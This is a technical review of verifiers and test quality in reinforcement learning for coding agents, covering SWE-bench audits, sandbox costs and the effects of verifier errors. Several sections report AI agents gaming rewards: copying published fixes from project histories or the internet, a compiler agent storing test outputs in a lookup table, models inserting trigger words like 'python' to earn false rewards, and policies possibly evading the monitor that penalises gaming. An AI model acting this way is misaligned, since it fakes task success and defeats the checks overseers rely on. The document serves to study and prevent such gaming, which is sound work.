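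*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) compared a model judge's decisions about tasks with human labels. The best version of the judge, which saw worked examples and the reference patch, had 100% precision and 83% recall on whether the instructions were clear, and 76% precision and 87% recall on whether the tests matched the instructions. If precision here refers to the tasks the judge approved, about a quarter of those had mismatched tests. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it often solved, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a task is difficult.

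### Training on better tasks and tests

Liu and colleagues tested their filter by training two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on the 7,500 accepted tasks and the other on 7,500 tasks that had passed the first pipeline, nearly all of which the judge had then rejected. Both sets had the same mix of tasks from the three collections. The copy trained on accepted tasks scored higher on held-out SWE-bench problems at all five points of comparison. By step 250 it had also mastered 35.3% of its training tasks, against 23.8% for the other copy. A task counts as mastered once all eight rollouts in a group solve it, and is then dropped from training.

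This is good evidence that the accepted tasks are more useful than the rejected ones, but it probably overstates the benefit of filtering an ordinary collection. Only about 9% of the comparison set came from tasks the judge had accepted, compared with about 42% expected in a random sample of the 17,861.

To repair the loose tests, the team then gave an agent the issue and the reference patch and had it write stricter ones. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The reference patch still had to pass, and the old code still had to fail. The agent produced acceptable tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. For another 281, it decided that the original tests were not loose, although it ran on the same model as the judge that had said they were.

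One repaired test was apparently meant to check that a list had one entry. The programmer had put the expected length where Python's testing tool takes an error message, so any non-empty list passed. The agent changed the test to compare the list with the exact contents expected.

For a controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained two policies on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter ones.

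| Tests used for the reward | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks mastered by step 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.5% (best up to step 350) | 40.9% |
| Strengthened | 59.1% (at step 200) | 29.0% |

The policy with the stricter tests mastered fewer tasks in training but did better on new ones. This is likely because the original tests had rewarded some wrong patches and counted those tasks as mastered. The 3.6-point gap is larger than the roughly 2 points by which repeated runs of one set-up differed in the team's other experiments, but most of the comparisons used a single run per setting.

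The benefits were less clear in the team's longest runs. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on R2E-Gym alone, with its original issues and tests, and 65.0% after training on the 7,500 accepted tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it scored 38.3% in both cases. On a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, it scored 60.5% with R2E-Gym and 59.7% with the accepted tasks. These runs also differed in some training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

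Liu and colleagues confirmed that all the stricter tests accept the reference patch and reject the old code. They checked on only 20 tasks that the new tests reject a shortcut the old tests had rewarded.

### Checking the audit itself

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows why such checks matter. The first version, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a wrong patch and that an automatic repair loop had fixed 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60. Rajan corrected both results after running more of the patches and tests.

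In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and its patches passed on 14 tasks. On three of these, every passing patch was essentially the reference fix and therefore correct. For the other 11, Rajan ran the passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs and found that they behaved differently. Excluding the three tasks with correct patches lowers the rate to 22.4%.

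A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more such patches. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks in each category, averaged over three runs for the newer model.

| Attacking model | Some patch passes | A passing patch behaves differently from the reference | The difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
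| Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The error rate of a set of tests therefore depends on who is looking for errors and what counts as one. A patch that differs from the reference on some unusual input may still be a valid solution, so the last column is the safer estimate of how many tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch. The tasks came from only two projects, astropy and Django, which further limits how far these rates apply.

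In the repair loop, one model wrote tests to catch each wrong patch, and another judged whether the tests would work. Three of the 11 tasks had no wrong patch to catch. When Rajan ran the new tests for the other eight, they caught all the wrong patches on only two. The run cost $3.60 in model use alone, or $1.80 per confirmed repair rather than the apparent $0.40.

The generated tests were often wrong. Of the 105 that ran to a clear result, 65 rejected the reference patch. The loop discarded these, but some of the remaining tests accepted both the reference patch and the wrong patch they were supposed to catch. A software fault also gave the test writer different wrong patches from the ones Rajan had verified, which partly explains the low repair count. In a later version, Rajan required each test to pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one. This produced working tests for 290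 of 324 wrong patches in a public training set.

That training set, SWE-smith, consists of rollouts that had passed their tests. Rajan first ran 873 of the patches and compared their behavior with that of the correct fixes. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the correct fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Other model reviews gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong.

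These rates are far below 57.8% because the models behind the training data were mostly trying to solve the tasks, while the attacking model was searching for wrong patches that would pass. The attack rate indicates how much a policy could exploit the tests if training led it to.

### Passing without solving the task

Hidden tests check only the finished patch, so the result is the same whether an agent worked out the fix or copied it. Because most tasks come from public projects, the original fix is usually public. Agents have sometimes looked up such fixes or interfered with the grading. Better tests cannot prevent copying, because a copied fix is correct code and should pass. Passing it is a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect the agent's own work.

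The Qwen team therefore logged each rollout's commands, edits and network use during training, and a monitor searched the logs for known kinds of gaming. Flagged rollouts received a penalty. Between training periods, an agent reviewed samples of recent rollouts for new tricks, and the team updated the monitor.

They then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A clean success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a gamed success passes them but triggers it. The last column is the sum of clean and gamed successes.

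| Benchmark | Training | Clean successes | Gamed successes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Without monitor | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| | With monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Without monitor | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| | With monitor | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Without monitor | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| | With monitor | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

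On average, gamed successes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell by almost eight points. Ranking by passes alone would have put the unmonitored model first on all three benchmarks.

Counting every gamed success as a failure underestimates what the unmonitored model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied published fixes on 351 tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to the site hosting the fixes, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, without copying.

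Another weakness of the Qwen team's result is that they used the same monitor to penalise gaming and to measure it. If the policy learned to game in ways the monitor missed, the measurement would miss them too. Regular reviews only reduce this risk.

Developers can also remove opportunities for gaming. Liu and colleagues deleted the later history from each repository and blocked outside network access. In 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks, these changes eliminated the gaming the researchers had found and lowered a Qwen model's success rate from 65% to 50%.

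### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and removed those with unclear issues or unfair tests. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

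In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test file for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task did not describe. For example, a pull request to the algebra library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests checked all three although the task described only one.

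The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training.

By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 97%, on Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed. It could have done so by remembering the published fixes, including function names that the tests require. It might also be better at guessing what maintainers would do, or the reviewers might have been too harsh.

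OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit by agents and researchers had found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers had found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a commenter who audited the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

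Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a corrected version in October 2026. They removed 89 of the 731 tasks and changed 391 of the remaining 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
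| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Many of the 480 changes only narrowed which tests the grader runs or added a short detail to the instructions, so they do not mean that two thirds of the tasks had been giving wrong verdicts. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that automatic audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. When they changed an instruction to fix a flagged problem, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

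Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. These results show that the tests for almost all the tasks now accept solutions by capable agents.

They don't show that the tests reject wrong solutions. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, and usually removed a task if they found its tests too weak. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to try to get wrong patches past the tests of 100 corrected tasks, and the tests for 23 of them accepted one. An audit of failed attempts will find tests that are too strict, but someone has to examine passing patches to find tests that are too loose.

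*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and the hidden requirements in its tests. A newer benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), includes some of the necessary checks from the start. It has 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for existing projects, each with its own grader. For nearly half of the tasks, the engineers also supplied alternative, lazy and adversarial patches, all of which the grader must classify correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%. Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them hard, so this score is not comparable with SWE-bench scores.

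## What it costs to run tests for coding agents

A coding agent needs a working copy of the project to repair the software, and the hidden tests also run in such a copy. Each rollout therefore occupies a sandbox from start to finish. Liu and colleagues, whose audit of training tasks appears above, also estimated what it would cost to rent the sandboxes for one of their training runs.

### The sandbox bill for one run

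The run trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight B200 GPUs. Two GPUs updated the model and six generated its responses. Up to 252 rollouts ran at once, each in its own sandbox. The run lasted 69.93 hours and logged about 138,600 rollouts.

The team based its estimate on eight Amazon servers, each with 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. Together they cost $24.44 an hour in September 2026, so the whole run comes to $1,709, or about 1.2 cents per rollout.

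Eight servers are enough for the 252 sandboxes only because the sandboxes share processors and memory. Each sandbox reserves a quarter of a processor and half a gigabyte of memory, but it can use up to four processors and 16 gigabytes when others on the same server are idle. If every sandbox used four processors at once, they would need 1,008 processors, about four times as many as the servers have.

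The team compared this with the list prices of seven companies that rent out sandboxes.

| Provider | Price per sandbox-hour | Price for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Eight shared Amazon servers | $0.097 | $1,709 |
| Northflank | $0.200 | $3,524 |
| Morph | $0.200 | $3,525 |
| Prime Intellect | $0.360 | $6,344 |
| Daytona | $0.461 | $8,121 |
| E2B | $0.461 | $8,121 |
| Modal | $0.668 | $11,772 |
| Runloop | $0.835 | $14,718 |

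The commercial prices are based on every sandbox reserving four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory for the whole run. Reserving that much on Amazon would take 32 servers and cost about $6,840. Three of the seven companies charge less than that. The low price in the first row therefore comes mostly from sandboxes sharing processors and memory. Several of the companies stop charging for processors and memory while a sandbox is paused, so a customer who paused idle sandboxes could pay less than the table shows. None of the prices includes network traffic, subscription fees or the engineers' time.

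Liu and colleagues paid almost nothing extra because they ran the sandboxes on spare processors and memory in the GPU machine. Anyone who rents such a machine has already paid for its processors. In a ten-minute sample from another run, more than 200 simultaneous rollouts used about 50 of the 176 available virtual processors at the peak. A team with heavier tests or more rollouts per machine could run out of spare capacity and have to rent more.

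### Sandboxes compared with GPUs

The estimate leaves out the GPUs, but *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a price for them. Sandman is the service that supplies sandboxes for Amazon's own training runs. In October 2026, Amazon's list price for a machine with eight B200s in its Mumbai region was $160.65 an hour, so 69.93 hours would cost about $11,230. The shared servers would add 15% to this cost, Northflank would add 31%, and Runloop would more than double it.

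For three of Amazon's training campaigns, Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. Their prices imply $0.10 to $0.20 per sandbox-hour, which is no cheaper than the shared servers in the table. But Amazon's runs used only 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, whereas the estimate for Liu and colleagues' run includes the cost of 252 sandboxes for eight GPUs, or 31.5 per GPU. The ratio of sandbox cost to GPU cost therefore varies widely between training systems, even when the sandboxes cost about the same.

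### Where the time in a rollout goes

The sandbox bill covers the whole rollout, and the final tests take up little of that time. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed each stage of 3,699 rollouts in *LEGO-RL*, a training system for coding agents.

| Stage | Mean | Median | Slowest 1% took at least | Share of mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the sandbox | 21.6 s | 7.7 s | 275 s | 2.3% |
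| Starting the agent software | 4.2 s | 4.0 s | 8 s | 0.5% |
| Agent's work | 840.5 s | 708.4 s | 2,801 s | 91.3% |
| Final tests | 35.9 s | 4.1 s | 929 s | 3.9% |
| Scheduling, clean-up and other | 20.3 s | 8.1 s | 966 s | 2.2% |

The mean time for the final tests is nine times the median because of a few very slow cases. More than 90% of the rollouts finished their tests faster than the mean. The slowest 1% took over 15 minutes each and account for at least a quarter of all time spent on final tests. Du and colleagues therefore set a separate time limit for each stage, so that a stuck test cannot run for as long as an agent may need.

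Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, found that the final tests took a similar share of the time in a different system. With ordinary containers and a 3-billion-parameter model, rollouts averaged 89 seconds of waiting for the environment and 277 seconds of running the agent. Computing the reward took another 15 seconds, or 4% of the total. They stopped agents after 300 seconds, so the other stages took a larger share of the time than they would in longer rollouts.

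In samples from two of Amazon's campaigns, sandboxes were idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetime, waiting for the model to generate its next action. In a separate sample, 198 sandboxes used 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had reserved. This low usage is why Liu and colleagues could fit so many sandboxes on a few servers. Amazon reserves the full amount for each sandbox, which costs more but prevents rollouts from interfering with each other.

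### What replacing the final tests would save

A reward model that scores the finished patch replaces the final tests, but the agent still needs a sandbox to work in. If sandbox costs are proportional to time, removing the 3.9% that Du and colleagues measured would cut the $1,709 bill by about $67. The reward model would also need GPU time. The saving can be larger for contest problems, because a model can write its program without a sandbox and the hidden tests may be the only code that runs.

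Grading patches without running tests would reduce the number of sandboxes much more than the bill. Amazon's system grades each patch in a fresh sandbox, so nothing the agent left behind can affect the result, and it sometimes runs the tests twice. About 60% of the 3.13 million sandboxes it created in two weeks were for grading. Each grading sandbox lasts only briefly, but creating it puts load on the cluster.

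Final tests can also delay training by more than their share of rollout time suggests. Yan and colleagues examined 3,734 training steps and identified which rollout the training program was waiting for each time it ran out of data. Running the tests accounted for 8% to 11% of step time with one test suite and 38% with two. Waiting for a fresh grading sandbox added another 4.5% to 6.8%. Tests are the last stage of a rollout, so the training program is often waiting for them. Removing the tests would not save all of this time, because the program would often wait for another rollout instead.

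Slow rollouts cause the longest delays when a whole batch has to finish before the next one starts. In one such workload, Du and colleagues found 31 stalls between batches, with a median of 39 minutes and a maximum of 136. They compared two training runs, one that waited for each batch and one that kept starting new rollouts while the model was being updated. In 7.5 hours, the first run completed three training steps and the second completed seven. After correcting for the second run's faster GPUs, they estimated 1.9 hours per step with waiting and 1.0 without.

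### Preparing sandboxes in advance

Installing software takes most of the time spent creating a sandbox, but developers can do it beforehand. They usually save the project and everything it needs as an image, a file from which a container starts. In Du and colleagues' tests, starting from a finished image took a median of 1.0 second, compared with 36.2 seconds for building the environment on the spot. Attaching a ready-made copy of the agent software instead of installing it reduced that step from 7.8 seconds to 0.5. Together these changes save about 42 seconds per rollout, more than the final tests take on average.

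The server also needs a copy of the image. In Amazon's records, creating a sandbox took 17.4 seconds if the server had to download the image first and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy. Du and colleagues shortened the download by fetching only the parts of an image that a program reads. For 100 images, this cut network traffic from 21.6 to 1.6 gigabytes, but programs read files more slowly the first time.

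A developer can go further and keep sandboxes running before they are needed. Yan and colleagues tried this for grading in three pairs of training runs. The typical wait for a grading sandbox fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours, mostly for idle sandboxes. Later training steps were not measurably faster: they were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a margin of error of about 30 seconds either way.

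The extra processor-hours for idle sandboxes cost about $20 to $40 per run at Amazon's list prices. The 16 GPUs in each run cost about $321 an hour, so the idle sandboxes would cover their cost if they shortened a run by four to seven minutes. The experiment was too small to show whether they saved that much time. Sandman creates sandboxes on demand by default.

### One second on a million rollouts

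Small delays add up over a large training run. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) calculate that one extra second on each of a million rollouts adds 278 worker-hours, where a worker is one sandbox with the capacity to run it. They all work at Daytona, which sells sandboxes and so has an interest in making these delays seem important.

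An extra second per rollout adds 278 worker-hours over a million rollouts, which is a small amount in this setting. With 252 sandboxes running at once, the run takes 66 minutes longer. At the prices above, that adds $27 for the sandboxes and, if the GPUs have to run for the extra time too, $177 for the GPUs. A million rollouts like Liu and colleagues' would cost about $93,000 in total, so the increase is 0.2%.

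Delays that recur with every command matter more. Graviet and colleagues calculate that a tenth of a second on each of 150 commands adds 4,167 worker-hours over a million rollouts. Yan and colleagues sent a command that does nothing to three sandbox systems and measured median response times of 2 milliseconds for their own, 14 for agent-sandbox and 204 for OpenSandbox. Over 150 commands, the gap between the fastest and slowest is 30 seconds per rollout. The team had spent more effort tuning its own system and acknowledges that its OpenSandbox set-up may not have been optimal.

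Graviet and colleagues also ran fixed sequences of 150 commands on four kinds of infrastructure, from single containers to full virtual machines. The fastest took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, a difference of 5,316 worker-hours over a million rollouts. A hosted sandbox, the kind of product Daytona sells, started the fastest. These times exclude time spent running the model and computing the reward. In a real 15-minute rollout, the 19-second difference would be about 2% of the total time.

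### Storage and scale

Each software project needs its own environment, and the images that store these environments take up a lot of space. According to Yuan and colleagues, SWE-Gym has a separate image for each of its 2,400 training tasks, and together they fill 6 terabytes. SWE-smith needs only 295 gigabytes for 50,000 tasks because many of them use the same version of a project with the same supporting software, so they can share an image.

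SWE-MiniSandbox replaces container images with a private folder for each task on a shared machine. It hides the rest of the file system from the task and copies in the project and its Python packages from compressed files. This reduced storage for SWE-bench Verified from 605 gigabytes to 89 gigabytes and average preparation time from 89 seconds to 24 seconds. Models trained with it scored about the same as models trained with containers. Its weaker isolation makes it less suitable for untrusted code, which is a drawback when agents may try to game their tests.

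The time saved also depends on how busy the machine is. With 128 environments on one machine, preparation took 20 seconds and computing the reward took 8.5 seconds. With 256, preparation took 116 seconds and the reward took 24, and rollouts took longer than with ordinary containers. Spreading the 256 environments over two machines brought preparation back down to 21 seconds. A team that runs sandboxes on spare capacity, as Liu and colleagues did, could see a similar slowdown, and tests of some correct patches might then time out.

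The largest systems run thousands of sandboxes at once. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a coding model from Moonshot AI, describes a system with over 25,000 images that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time. At the 1.2 gigabytes per task that SWE-bench Verified needs, 25,000 images would take up about 30 terabytes. Building images is also unreliable. In one collection, an automatic procedure that chose a Python version, installed the listed packages and tried to fix missing ones produced a working environment for 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks.

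At this scale, creating and deleting sandboxes is itself a problem. Amazon's runs averaged 1.8 new sandboxes per second in one campaign, but when two runs started together, requests reached 132 in a second. Such bursts can overload the services that approve new sandboxes and assign network addresses, even when many processors are free. In the last of the four campaigns, only 69.5% of recorded attempts to start a rollout obtained a sandbox. The failures were concentrated in 12 of 39 runs, where each retry counted as another attempt. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts succeeded.

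Clean-up fails when a training program stops waiting for a sandbox that the cluster is still creating. The sandbox then starts, but no program uses or deletes it. In one stress test, this left at least 4,181 more sandboxes running than there were agents. At $0.10 to $0.20 an hour for a full-size sandbox, a surplus of that size would cost roughly $400 to $800 an hour. Sandman now tracks each request until it confirms that the sandbox is gone.

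### Keeping environments in working order

An environment that gives correct verdicts on one system may give wrong ones on another. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under several conditions, and 15 passed under some and failed under others. Eleven of these changed verdict when the sandbox had no internet access. Before training, Amazon's system therefore repeats the standard check, on the old code and on the reference patch, under the exact settings of the training run. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task and costs at most three cents. Repairing faulty tasks takes far longer. Correcting SWE-Bench Pro took about two hours of an engineer's time per task reviewed.

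Other faults appear only during training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments covering software, finance, mathematics and other work. They had audited the environments beforehand, but still made 305 fixes to 114 of them during a 200-step training run. Every one to three days, they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for crashes, suspicious commands and clusters of identical scores. They also rebuilt the best submissions in each environment to see what the submissions actually did.

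| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed answers or hidden test names | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls or resource limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader gave wrong results or the task was broken | 34 |
| Agents working in parallel interfered with one another | 24 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Files, project history or the network exposed the solution | 14 |

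The table shows six of the 13 kinds of fault that the team listed, and some environments had several of these faults. Many of them also appeared in public collections of software tasks. For example, SWE-rebench V2 listed each hidden test by name after a failed submission, and SWE-Gym left the original fix in the project's history.

When one fault was fixed, agents often found another. After the team removed later changes from the project histories in a collection called OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some tasks need to download packages, so the team could not cut off the network. Instead, it wrote rules for which sites and files each sandbox could reach.

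In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One agent used a compiler already on the machine to work out the results for the public test programs, then stored them in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The grader changed names and spacing in the test programs to prevent this, but the agent's table lookup ignored both. When the team also changed how numbers were written in the programs and added redundant symbols, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

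Safeguards can cause wrong verdicts. The team had to fix 23 environments in which checks blocked legitimate submissions or faults hid results from the agents.

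## What wrong verdicts do to a model in training

Random verifier errors usually slow training without stopping it. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because training teaches it to do so. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added known errors to an accurate verifier, or trained the same model with weak and strong test sets.

### Random errors

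Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of *f* and a false negative rate of *n*. A wrong response then earns *f* on average, and a correct one earns 1 − *n*. If *r* is the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

*average reward = f + J × r, where J = 1 − f − n*

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. This removes *f*, which is the same for every response, and leaves an average reward gap of J (Youden's index) between correct and wrong responses. A perfect verifier leaves a gap of 1. If J is 0.5, each step pushes the policy half as hard in the right direction, so training takes about twice as many steps. At J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy learns nothing. Below 0, it accepts wrong responses more often, and training makes the policy worse.

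Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a rule-based checker and a model judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the checker accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi, so its J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. The judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

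GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the slowdown is not exactly proportional to J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by this standard deviation. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers, for a problem the policy solves half the time and one it solves 5% of the time.

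| Verifier | J | Gap at 50% solved | Gap at 5% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rules | 0.896 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Model judge | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The judge provides 51% of the perfect verifier's signal on the easier problem, in line with J, but only 23% on the harder one. Of 1,000 responses to the harder problem, it accepts 42 of the 50 correct ones and 319 of the 950 wrong ones, so most of the responses that training reinforces are wrong.

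The derivation assumes that an error depends only on whether the response is correct, so the two error rates must be the same for every problem and answer format, and must not change as the policy changes. Real checkers violate this because they reject particular formats and make more errors on particular problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined groups of eight rollouts and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on the same problem, where independent failures would give 0. Gupta and Joshi caution that the problem's difficulty may explain part of this correlation. The policy must also solve a problem occasionally, or there are no correct responses to reinforce.

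### Flipped verdicts on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on its tests, then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. For each setting they trained Qwen2.5-3B five times, for 1,410 steps, and measured its accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
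|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was just below zero. As the model got worse, it may have written longer responses that exceeded the length limit. These would get no reward even if they were on the right track, which would lower J further and make the model worse still.

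At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, as the formula above explains. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, a verifier that makes only false negatives provides 52% of the perfect signal, and one that makes only false positives provides 23%. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, that accuracy eventually rises faster when there are no false negatives. Their runs probably ended too early for this to matter.

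The formula also predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives once the policy solves more than half of its attempts. This might explain a conflicting result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, where accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives in experiments with two small Qwen models on GSM8K. GSM8K is easy enough that the models may have solved most of their attempts, though the difference in task could matter in other ways.

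Rad and colleagues also predict that any verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy if training continues long enough. Their runs can't confirm this, because the noisy ones were still behind when they ended. In the GSM8K experiments, generating more rollouts per problem did not close the gap, and each increase helped less than the last. This is evidence against using more compute to recover the lost accuracy, but it doesn't test the prediction directly, because the prediction is about more training steps. The prediction fails if training includes a KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The policy then settles at an accuracy that depends on J.

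J alone doesn't determine how much noise a model can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, for a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another experiment, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that reversing a unanimous group leaves it unanimous, so its advantages stay at zero, while reversing a single verdict in that group creates a training signal where there should be none.

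### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that depend on what the response contains. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can generate unlimited problems of this kind and check every answer exactly. They made one verifier accept every response containing the word "python", whatever its answer, and another accept any answer within 10% of the correct one.

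The table shows the accuracy of two models on new sums after up to 500 training steps.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
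| Accepts responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The models learned to open with "Certainly" and then work out the sum, mostly correctly. Soon almost every response contained the word and got a reward of 1. Responses within each group then had the same reward, so training had no signal left and accuracy stopped rising. The same happened with nearly correct answers, where the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50.

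With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. One such response gave −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. A response containing "python" always received a reward, while a normal attempt received one only if it was correct, which for Qwen was about a fifth of the time at first. Training therefore favoured the fake programs over real arithmetic until the models could hardly add.

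Egashira and colleagues use a measure called conditional advantage to predict which words cause a collapse. They sample responses from the untrained model, compute each response's advantage using a perfect verifier, and average it over the responses that contain the word. A positive value means these responses are correct more often than others to the same problem. The team trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative value caused collapses. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a value of −0.13. The model trained on it ended at 2% accuracy because it repeated the prompt instead of answering. "To the result" had a value of +0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. Rarer phrases with a negative value often did no harm, because the policy stopped producing them before it learned to exploit them.

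A low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. The "python" verifier made only false positives, so J was 1 minus its false positive rate. That rate was low at first and rose as the policy learned the trick. In another test, the team changed a verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the true value. It then made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

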